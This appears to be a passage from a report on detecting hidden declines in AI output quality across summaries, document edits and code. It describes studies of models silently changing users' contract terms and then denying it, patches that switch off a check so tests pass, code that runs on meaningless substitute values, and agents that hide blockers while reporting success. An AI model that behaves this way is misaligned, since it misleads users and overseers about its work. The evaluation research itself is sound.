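LMSYS acknowledges that its style control analysis is observational. It uses whatever answers the models happened to write, without changing length or formatting independently of content. An answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it works through the problem step by step. Style control would then attribute some of the answer's success to length and subtract too much from the model's score.

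Scale AI's adjustment for loading time shows how a correction could penalize real quality. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but says other factors could explain the pattern. Models that reason before answering are slower, and on difficult prompts they did better than the same models without the extra reasoning. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, part of that drop was a penalty for being better.

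Liu (2026) analyzed about 98,000 Arena votes using 11 features of style. The coefficient for word count was 0.58, but only 0.14 among models with similar overall win rates. Much of the apparent advantage of long answers may therefore come from stronger models writing more. This is less of a problem for Arena's correction, which already accounts for differences in strength between models. But the correction still can't separate length from content when the same model writes a longer and better answer to one question than to another.

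Liu's further conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models overstates the result. For one winning and one losing answer drawn at random from these close contests, the style features identified the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Experiments that change the form but keep the content are better evidence, and they suggest that some of the reward for length is undeserved. Steyvers and colleagues found this with human readers, and Soumik found it with some LLM judges. But these experiments don't show how much of Arena's length coefficient reflects padding rather than useful content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials to find out.

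For now, it makes sense to look at both the corrected and uncorrected scores. If the uncorrected score is steady but the corrected one has fallen, length or formatting may be making up for weaker content in the new version, and a developer should check a sample of its answers against a reference.

### Why the correction can't reveal a hidden decline

In a hidden decline, both the raw and the corrected score can stay steady while the answers get worse. If the old and new versions produce answers with the same length and layout, every style difference *z* in a head-to-head comparison is zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model whatever the coefficients are. If raters split their votes evenly because they missed the new errors, the estimated difference in strength between the versions is also zero.

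Comparing the two versions through a third model doesn't help. Suppose each version is compared with the same rival, whose strength is *c*, and the style terms add up to *k* in both cases. The formula uses (old strength − *c* + *k*) for the old version and (new strength − *c* + *k*) for the new one. Subtracting one from the other removes both *c* and *k* and leaves only the difference in strength, so style control may move the versions up or down the ranking, but only together.

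Adding more style features would not solve the problem either, because the regression uses only the models' identities, the style of their answers and the votes. If an update changes the model's name but not the style of its answers or the votes they receive, the regression cannot detect a decline.

Correcting a score for length can leave a large rating error in place. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers rated correct long answers only 66 Elo points above long answers with several major factual errors, while experts rated them 270 points above. Both kinds of answer were about 100 words long, so a correction for length would have left the crowd's 66-point gap almost unchanged. The 204-point difference between the crowd and the experts comes from errors that the crowd overlooked or forgave, and only a different kind of check could close it.

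Arena has started to collect other kinds of evidence for *agents*, models that carry out tasks using software tools. According to Arena, the agent ranking it launched in June 2026 uses signals such as repeated attempts and users' expressions of disapproval, and later versions also count failed commands. In October it added an index of problems such as false attribution and claiming to have finished a task that isn't done. These signals can also be wrong. Arena's original rules for spotting failed commands flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors, so it replaced them with an LLM judge.

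## How can lost or altered content be found in summaries and edited documents?

Summaries and edited documents come with a built-in reference, because an evaluator can compare them with the text the model started from. The hard part is making that comparison sensitive to small changes in meaning. Suppose a model has to summarize this invented notice:

> The clinic treated 412 patients in March, up from 380 in February. Its manager credited longer opening hours. She warned that the clinic would close on Sundays from June unless the council renewed its grant.

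One version of the model writes:

> The clinic treated 412 patients in March, up from 380 in February, which its manager credited to longer opening hours.

A later version writes the same sentence with 472 instead of 412. Nobody would rate it less fluent, and word-overlap scores, which measure how many words two texts share, barely change. Of the 20 words in the first summary, 18 also appear in the notice, compared with 17 in the second. If the later version had kept the right number but written "saw" for "treated" and "attributed" for "credited", only 16 words would have matched, so two harmless synonyms would have lowered the score twice as much as the wrong figure did.

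Checking each claim against the notice gives a much clearer result. The summary makes three main claims (the March figure, the February figure and the manager's explanation), and one of them is false in the later version.

### Claim-by-claim checking

To check a summary, the evaluator splits it into claims, finds the source passages relevant to each claim, decides whether they support it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Language models can do all of this automatically. Gharsallah and colleagues found that such methods tracked the damage to an answer more closely than a judge's single overall verdict did. However, errors can occur at each step.

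Splitting a summary into separate claims can change what a sentence means. If a summary correctly reports that the clinic will close on Sundays unless the council renews its grant, a careless split produces "the clinic will close on Sundays", which the source notice doesn't support. Splitting can also hide an error. If a summary wrongly presents one event as the cause of another and the split separates the two events, both claims pass the check.

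A checker can easily find the evidence in a three-sentence notice because it can read all of it. With a 200-page report it has to search, and it may find an early estimate but miss the correction 90 pages later. Some claims also have no single supporting passage. To confirm that a report never mentions staffing, for example, the checker has to read all of it.

Whether an addition counts as an error is often debatable. A summary might add that March has 31 days, which is true but not in the notice. Annotators for *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries by ten language models, labeled an addition "benign" if general knowledge supported it, "unwanted" if it was contradictory or unsupported, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model needs to decide how to count such cases before seeing the results.

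The last step is to combine the verdicts. If the score is the share of claims that the source supports, a summary with one wrong figure among 40 claims gets 97.5%. Failing any summary with an unsupported claim is stricter, but a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would then fail about 55% of fully supported 40-claim summaries (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A model can also raise its share of supported claims by making fewer claims, so it helps to report the number of claims too.

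False alarms can hide a decline even when the tool that checks for unsupported claims is fairly good, because most claims in a summary are supported. Suppose the share of unsupported claims doubles from 2% to 4%, and the checker flags 70% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones. The share of claims it flags rises only from 6.3% to 7.6%, and most flags are false alarms both times. If a careful person then reviews the flagged claims, the confirmed errors rise from 1.4% to 2.8% of all claims, which makes the doubling visible again.

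### How often do people and models catch inconsistencies?

People checking summaries miss many errors, and different people miss different ones. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), annotators and three experts separately judged whether summaries of stories were faithful to the originals. The experts, who were the researchers themselves and settled their labels together, found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had missed but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. A third procedure flagged 36 summaries that the annotators had accepted, although the researchers still had to check whether those objections were right. The annotators' agreement with the experts, and with the third procedure, was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

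One round of human labels is therefore an unreliable reference for testing an automatic checker, because a checker that finds a real error the labelers missed will be scored as wrong.

Planting errors gives more dependable labels. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), people verified a small set of summaries, and the researchers then generated many edited versions. Annotators found it fairly easy to judge whether a single edit had introduced an inconsistency, and they agreed well with each other. The resulting benchmark, SummEdits, covers ten kinds of text, including legal, financial and sales documents. The researchers estimated human performance at over 90%, well above every model they tested. These results are consistent with StorySumm's, since checking one known edit is much easier than looking for an unknown number of errors in a whole summary.

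Models had improved somewhat by the time of *SummExecEdit* (2024), which used a different editing method to produce harder cases. The best detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged 73% of summaries correctly. The test also asked models to explain the inconsistency, and Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score for detection and explanation, at only 0.49. Shah and colleagues found the same problem with outdated citations, where a judge could reject a faulty answer without identifying the fault.

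Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make by themselves, so FaithBench used real summaries. It chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries, and the detectors it tested were right only about half the time. When two detectors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so choosing such cases pulls average accuracy toward 50%, below what the detectors would reach on ordinary summaries.

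A better prompt can help even on these hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, and with this method even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9% on FaithBench. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a discrimination of about 0.44.

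A weak detector can still rank models roughly correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. FaithBench's human-labeled ranking of the ten models largely agreed with a popular public leaderboard. All these detectors are at least a year and a half old, so current ones are probably more accurate.

### Omissions and coverage questions

Both summaries of the clinic's notice leave out the warning about Sunday closures, yet every claim in the first one is true. A claim-by-claim check can't detect this omission because it only checks claims that appear in the summary.

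To find omissions, an evaluator has to start from the source. One way is to write questions and answers from the source before looking at any summary. A person or model then answers the questions using only the summary, with "not stated" as an option. The answer to "What could happen to the clinic's opening days in June?" would be "not stated" for both summaries. The answer to "How many patients did the clinic treat in March?" would be 412 for one and 472 for the other, so these questions can also catch an altered detail if one of them covers it.

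Every summary leaves something out, so a single coverage score is hard to interpret. It is more useful to compare two versions of a system on the same questions. If 80% of the questions could be answered from the old version's summaries and only 65% can be answered from the new version's, the new version is dropping content that the old one kept. Whether that matters depends on the questions, so someone who knows what readers need should choose them, or at least mark the essential ones.

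Badly written questions can inflate the score. For example, "Did the manager warn about Sunday closures?" suggests its own answer. A model may also answer from general knowledge, so the evaluator should first ask the questions without the summary and remove those the model answers correctly. If the same model writes both the questions and the summaries, it may overlook the same details in both.

Checks should include separate questions about qualifications, because models often drop them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tested "senior" agents, which combine reports from other agents into a final answer, on public records from peer review, appeal courts and parliamentary inquiries. Across eight models and more than 12,000 trials, senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings, but they dropped witnesses' stated limitations in up to 65% of the claims they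 cited. If a witness said that a figure was a rough estimate for one region and the report gives only the figure, a lenient claim check would pass it because the figure has a real source.

Su measured this by making controlled changes to the source material and checking whether the final answer changed. Prompts that spelled out the senior agent's duties reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The prompts also changed behavior in the control conditions, so some of the improvement may not have come from more careful reading.

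### Checking an edit against the original and the request

An edit should make the requested change and leave everything else alone. A program can list every difference between the old and new documents, and for a narrow request this list is nearly all the evaluator needs.

*TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on repairing documents written in typesetting languages such as TeX and Typst. The documents had faults that stopped them from compiling into a finished page. Between 13.6% and 18.5% of the repairs that compiled had materially altered the text, so a document that compiles still needs to be checked for changed content. The models also ranked differently on how well they restored the original text than on how often their repairs compiled.

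A list of differences is less helpful when the model should have changed something and didn't. If the clinic corrects its March figure from 412 to 360, the unchanged words "up from 380" become false. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models update the text that depends on a changed fact in scientific manuscripts. Its harder cases are 461 passages, in 89 manuscripts, that depend on the fact implicitly or in free wording, so a simple search would miss them. The best of five systems updated 70.5% of these passages correctly and the worst 14.8%. Telling the best model to plan its edits first lowered its score to 55.5%. An LLM judge did some of the scoring, so these rates are approximate.

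Evaluators can also compare an output with the user's request. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms that two parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model changed or weakened the terms without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. In legal work, the two Claude models together had a rate of 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the rest.

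An evaluator needs to check a draft contract against a list of the requested terms, because a contract that gives a customer 30 days to pay reads just as well as one that gives 60. The change might be sensible, but a user who doesn't know about it can't decide whether to accept it. Asking the model afterwards is only partly reliable. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over four turns of conversation, the model admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In 20.0% it denied the edit, deflected or kept its caveats.

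### Round-trip tests

To check a large edit, such as reorganizing a ledger or rewriting a schedule, the evaluator also needs a correct version to compare it with. Writing these by hand for hundreds of documents is slow. In a *round-trip test*, the evaluator instead asks the model to make a reversible change and then undo it. If both steps are perfect, the result matches the original document, so the original serves as the reference.

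Laban and colleagues used this method in their experiment on long tasks. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, and related files that the task doesn't require, since people at work rarely hand over only the documents that are needed.

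Each pair consists of a forward instruction, such as splitting a ledger, and a backward one that reverses it. If *D* is the original document, the test runs as follows:

edited document = model(*D*, forward instruction)

*D*′ = model(edited document, backward instruction)

score = similarity(*D*, *D*′)

The model does each step in a new session, so it can't look back at the original when undoing the edit. Since a perfect round trip restores the original document, the researchers could chain ten of them together (20 edits) and measure the damage after each one.

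Detecting lost or altered content this way depends on the similarity function, and Laban and colleagues wrote one for each domain. A program converts each version of the document into structured data, which for a recipe means ingredients, steps and tips. It then compares the two sets of data. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while writing it as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect. To test each function, the researchers deleted known portions of a document. Removing a quarter of its blocks, for instance, had to lower the score by at least a quarter.

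| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure | Share of all losses from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Across all 19 models, these failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the losses. Better models mainly had fewer large failures and had them later, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none.

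If a document goes through ten round trips, each an edit followed by its reversal, and one causes most of the damage, a reviewer who inspects three at random has a 70% chance of missing it. Checking the document at the end is safer, because the damage is usually still there. Even when an edit can't be reversed, some properties should stay the same. For example, splitting a ledger into files should not change the number of entries or their total, and a program can check both.

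Results varied widely by domain. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 edits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code or repetitive, structured data. Longer documents also degraded more. In a separate experiment with GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 edits, compared with 59.9 for documents of about 10,000 tokens.

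Varying the edits also made the damage worse. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when it cycled through different ones. An evaluation that repeats one kind of edit would therefore miss much of the loss.

### Deleted or altered?

The type of damage affects how easily someone can notice it. A document that has lost a third of its entries looks shorter, but one with altered entries may look exactly as it should. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ledger entries or recipe steps. Let *c* be the number of elements that came back divided by the number in the original, up to a maximum of 1. With the score on a scale from 0 to 1,

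loss from deletion = 1 − *c*

loss from alteration = *c* − score

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.75, the five deleted entries account for 0.05 of the 0.25 loss, and alteration accounts for the other 0.20. In the 38 domains where counting items made sense, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

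The count can understate deletion, because a model that drops one entry and duplicates another leaves the total unchanged. A second analysis labeled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures. In both analyses, most of the stronger models' errors were alterations. A developer who checks only document length may therefore catch a smaller share of the damage as models improve.

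### Can a general-purpose measure replace the special programs?

Writing a similarity function for every type of document takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether simpler measures would do. They compared the scores from their own functions on 9,851 reconstructed documents with word overlap, several measures based on language-model representations of the text, and ratings from an LLM judge, GPT 5.4, which was given both documents and rated their equivalence in meaning from 0 to 100.

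GPT 5.4 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.634, but some documents were easy to score because they had come back nearly empty or far too long. Among the roughly 47% whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge explained about 40% of the variance for all documents and 22% for those of similar length. The paper's statement that general measures capture "at most 25% of the variance" is therefore true only of the second group. That group is the relevant one for a hidden decline, because a big change in length is visible without checking the content.

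The measures also made different kinds of errors. Word overlap penalized harmless rewording, as it did with the clinic's notice. The LLM judges and some of the other measures gave high scores to damaged documents that looked similar to the originals.

These comparisons treat the domain-specific score as the truth, but the researchers acknowledge that a scoring program can overlook some aspects of a document's meaning. In such cases, the judge may have been right. The researchers also asked the judge for a single rating of a document several pages long. Asking it about one entry or claim at a time might have worked better.

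### What a round trip can miss

A model that ignored every instruction and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. Models attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them, but did only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

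Errors can also cancel out. If a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong rate and later converts it back at the same wrong rate, the original figures return and the test misses both errors. The researchers considered exact cancellation unlikely. They found real damage when they inspected low-scoring documents, but this couldn't reveal errors that left the score high.

The score covers an edit and its reversal together, so it can't show which of them went wrong. A user who asks for a change and never reverses it may see only part of the measured loss. The method also excludes tasks that have no exact inverse, such as summarizing a report or improving its style. The experiment included no human editors, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

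In the main experiment, models had to write out the whole document after every edit, so they could damage parts they had no reason to touch. The most contested result comes from a test that gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of about six points after 20 edits.

Willison objected on the forum Hacker News that reading and then writing a whole file is the same risky process with an extra step. Coding agents usually have a command that replaces one passage without touching the rest of the file. Models with Python could have written such replacements themselves, but mostly did not. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone for only 10% of its edits, and GPT 5.4 for 45%. GPT 5.4 also lost only about three points from using tools, compared with nine for GPT 4.1, which somewhat supports Willison's view that better editing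 tools would help. Such tools would probably help least with tasks that reorganize the whole document, such as splitting and merging, which were among the hardest for GPT 5.2.

The researchers replied to the wider discussion in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which Microsoft released in May 2026. They described the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure whether users get their work done, and agreed that their tool setup did not represent commercial products. They wrote that such products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, but reported no measurements of the reduction.

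Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment, and scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so a 25% loss is probably too pessimistic for today's best systems. The dated figure matters less to a developer who wants to know whether an update has made a system worse. The developer can run the same documents and instructions through both versions, with the tools that customers actually use, and directly compare the scores, which more polished prose can't raise.

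## How can defects be found in code that runs and reads well?

An evaluator can run a program and watch what it does, which nobody can do with a summary or a contract. But each run covers only the input that somebody chose. This Python function divides a restaurant bill:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    """Divide a bill equally and return each person's share in cents."""
    share = total_cents // people   # whole cents only, so no rounding errors
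    return [share] * people         # one share per person
```

A programmer might test the function by splitting $10.00 among four people and $9.00 among three. It returns 250 cents each and 300 cents each, so it passes both tests. But if three people split $10.00, it returns 333 cents each, which leaves the total one cent short of the bill. The `//` operator discards the remainder, and the comment beside it describes this mistake as a precaution.

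Both tests used amounts that divide evenly, as made-up examples often do. A passing test proves only that the program gave the expected answer for one input on one machine, so any conclusion about other inputs is a guess. Students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment made this kind of guess when they approved wrong programs after a few simple tests.

Suppose a faulty program fails on a share *p* of all inputs. The chance that *n* random tests all miss the fault is

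(1 − *p*)^*n*

`split_bill` is wrong about 79% of the time with random totals and between two and ten people, so two random tests would both miss the fault less than 5% of the time. A fault that affects one input in a thousand is much harder to find, and 1,000 random tests would all miss it 37% of the time.

To test with random inputs, the evaluator also needs a way to tell whether the output is right. For this function, it is enough to check that the shares add up to the bill. For most programs, the evaluator needs a trusted program that does the same job.

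### What more tests revealed

HumanEval, once the standard test of code-writing models, has 164 small programming tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates many more tests. A language model proposes new inputs, and the system makes variations on them and runs a correct solution to the task to get the right answers. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval.

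Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, although their code had not changed. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports an average drop in scores of 13.6% to 15.3%, depending on how many attempts each model got per task.

EvalPlus also comes in a reduced version that is 47 times smaller than HumanEval+ but about as good at catching wrong programs, so the number of tests was not the main reason for the improvement. The reduced version has around 15 tests per task, roughly twice the original number, chosen because they expose faults that other tests miss.

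A developer comparing two versions of a model can run both sets of tests on the code each one writes. If the newer version does as well as the older one on the simple tests but worse on the thorough ones, its code still handles the obvious cases but fails more often on the others.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

HumanEval's tasks are short exercises. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, uses real faults reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the fault, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests written by the project's developers, which the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen the problems, and the 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified,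 for a time the most quoted measure of AI coding ability.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the fault themselves, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked how many passing patches from three AI coding tools were wrong. They began by running all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of these patches failed.

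They then compared each patch with the developers' own fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives both to a language model and prompts it to write tests that one will pass and the other will fail. These tests showed a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A vague fault report may allow several reasonable fixes, so not every difference is an error. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Combining the two checks, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by a little over six points.

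One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, creating a point on a plane failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even when there were none. The developers corrected the faulty check, while the AI tool switched it off in that mode. This removed the error, but the library would now also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. SWE-bench's tests included no such coordinates. A reviewer would have had trouble too, because both patches change only a line or two, and telling which is right requires reading the definitions of two other functions.

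These figures also give a rough false acceptance rate for the tests. If wrong patches were 11% of those accepted and made up 6.4 points of the score, the average score was about 58%, so about 52% of the problems had a correct patch and 48% did not. The tests accepted wrong patches for 6.4 of those 48 points, or about 13%. That is probably an underestimate, since Wang and colleagues counted only patches they were sure were wrong. It is still much lower than the 65% that Wen and colleagues measured for people reading a persuasive argument, and polite comments or tidy layout can't raise it.

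### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 the benchmark had lost much of its standing, mostly for other reasons. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct code. In one problem, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name.

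The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and OpenAI audited only the ones that were hard for its model. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems in the whole benchmark were flawed. The two may have defined "flawed" differently.

Flaws of this kind do limited harm to a comparison between two versions of a model. If neither version can pass 16% of the problems, a ten-point fall in accuracy on the rest shows up as a fall of about 8.4 points overall.

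The other flaw OpenAI described is worse for this purpose. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one description, wrote out the exact fix. A model that has memorized the fix will pass even if it now handles unfamiliar code poorly. If a new version has seen more of the answers than the old one, its score can rise even though it has become worse at solving new problems.

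OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, many of the tests are too strict. But some check too little and can pass an incomplete fix. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged this the main problem in 9.4% of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Hiding the tests does not prevent such copying when the project files include the solution.

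### Would a maintainer accept it?

Passing the tests is not the standard that real projects use. Open-source projects have *maintainers*, experienced programmers who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four of them to do this for AI-written patches, and published the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). ("PR" stands for pull request, the usual form in which a programmer proposes a change.)

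Maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. These were mixed in with the models' patches, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each one.

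The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their standards evidently vary from person to person or year to year. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged. The size of the adjusted gap depends heavily on the human baseline, which METR treated as exact when calculating its margins of error. With only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but 24 points is a rough estimate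 of its size.

Some rejections don't reflect a defect in substance. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the fault, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Someone looking for a hidden decline should count these reasons separately, because a model that writes neater code with more bugs could have the same merge rate as before.

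The reasons also showed changes between models that a single score would have hidden. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more that did so without properly fixing the fault. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely changed, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

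METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower rise.

The study may understate the models' ability, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, though they would normally insist on having them. The patches were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison. That comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Larger changes presumably leave more room for faults that no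 test covers.

### Language models as code reviewers

Maintainers are scarce, so it is tempting to have a language model read the code instead. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how easily such a judge is misled. They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, all written by people. They removed the comments, then made six kinds of change that leave a program's behavior exactly as it was:

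- a comment claiming that an expert wrote the code
- a comment claiming that a beginner wrote it
- the comment "correct code"
- comments that describe the wrong task
- variable names replaced by 24 random letters
- an extra function that the program never uses

All the judges changed some of their verdicts. The comment "correct code" raised acceptance most consistently. The table gives the results for Python, with discrimination calculated from the published accuracy on correct and incorrect programs.

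| Judge | Wrong programs accepted: no comment → "correct code" | Discrimination: no comment → "correct code" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 0.45 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% → 41.9% | 0.33 → 0.41 |

The comment made every judge accept more wrong programs, but also more correct ones, so the judges' ability to tell them apart hardly fell and in two cases rose. As with formatting, the problem arises when only the new version of a system adds the comment. With GPT-4o as the judge, if a system's accuracy fell from 80% to 70% while it started adding the comment, its approval rate would rise from about 75% to 79%.

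Few coding assistants label their work "correct code", so that exact case is artificial. More surprisingly, Gemini accepted more programs when they had long random variable names, which make code harder for a person to read. Padding programs with eight useless functions also raised the share of wrong programs it approved from 36.5% to 53%. Misleading comments made judges reject correct programs, which was reasonable because any maintainer would want a comment that describes the wrong task removed.

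Asking Gemini to devise test cases before giving its verdict did not help. It became somewhat harder to sway, but its discrimination on unaltered programs fell from 0.43 to 0.34. These judges are all old now, and newer ones may well do better. But the main advantage of code is that it can be run, and a judge that only reads it makes no use of that.

Researchers have also trained models to find bugs. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, the 2024 model that outperformed individual human reviewers, on ChatGPT-written code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had just discovered it. When CriticGPT reviewed code with naturally occurring errors, trainers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported problems that weren't there.

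More recent AI reviewers can open files, run tests and look at earlier attempts. OpenAI used agents like this alongside human engineers in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Based on the agents' findings, a researcher marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 34.1%. The biggest disagreement was over tests that check too little, where the agents' figure was 4.1% and the engineers' was 9.4%. If the engineers were right, which is not certain, the agents were weakest at noticing what was missing, which is also the hardest kind of error to see in a summary. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 caught the faulty Claude Code change that Opus 4.6 had missed, which suggests that such results can quickly become outdated.

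### Do newer assistants fail silently?

When a program crashes, its user at least knows that something is wrong. In January 2026 Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders, argued in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that newer coding assistants are more likely to avoid crashes by producing something plausible but false.

Twiss wrote a short program that tried to add 1 to a column of data that did not exist, then gave several OpenAI models the error message and told them to fix the program and return only code. There was no real fix, because the data was missing. A helpful answer would point this out, or at least add a check for the column. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nearly always did one or the other. In all ten of its attempts, GPT-5 used the row numbers in place of the missing column, which produced code that ran without errors but filled the new column with meaningless numbers.

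This test demonstrates the problem well, but it covered only one error and one prompt. Even for that prompt, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and the test can't show how often assistants behave this way on ordinary work. The prompt also demanded code alone, which removed the obvious place for a warning. Twiss suspected that models learn the habit from users who accept any code that runs. This explanation fits the incentive that Wen and colleagues described, but the test can't confirm it.

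The habit is also probably not new. A tool older than GPT-5 wrote the SymPy patch, which similarly removed the complaint without fixing the cause.

A developer's own tests give better evidence of a change between versions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its new models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that on two they were less likely to report that something, such as a missing file, had stopped them from doing the work. OpenAI says that instructions it has since added to Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce these omissions.

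A fault can also be in the agent's account of the code. Suppose an agent can't find a file of product prices, writes in typical prices so that the program will run, and reports that the task is complete. The user may never open the program. The code would pass a test that supplies its own price file, and it would also pass a review of its logic.

Coding agents usually log each command, each file they open and each error they receive, and a program can compare this log with the final report. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the log should contain a test run after the last edit, with no failures. If the log contains a "file not found" error that the agent never resolved, the report should include it. Vanik used the same kind of log to count how many files Claude Code read before each edit.

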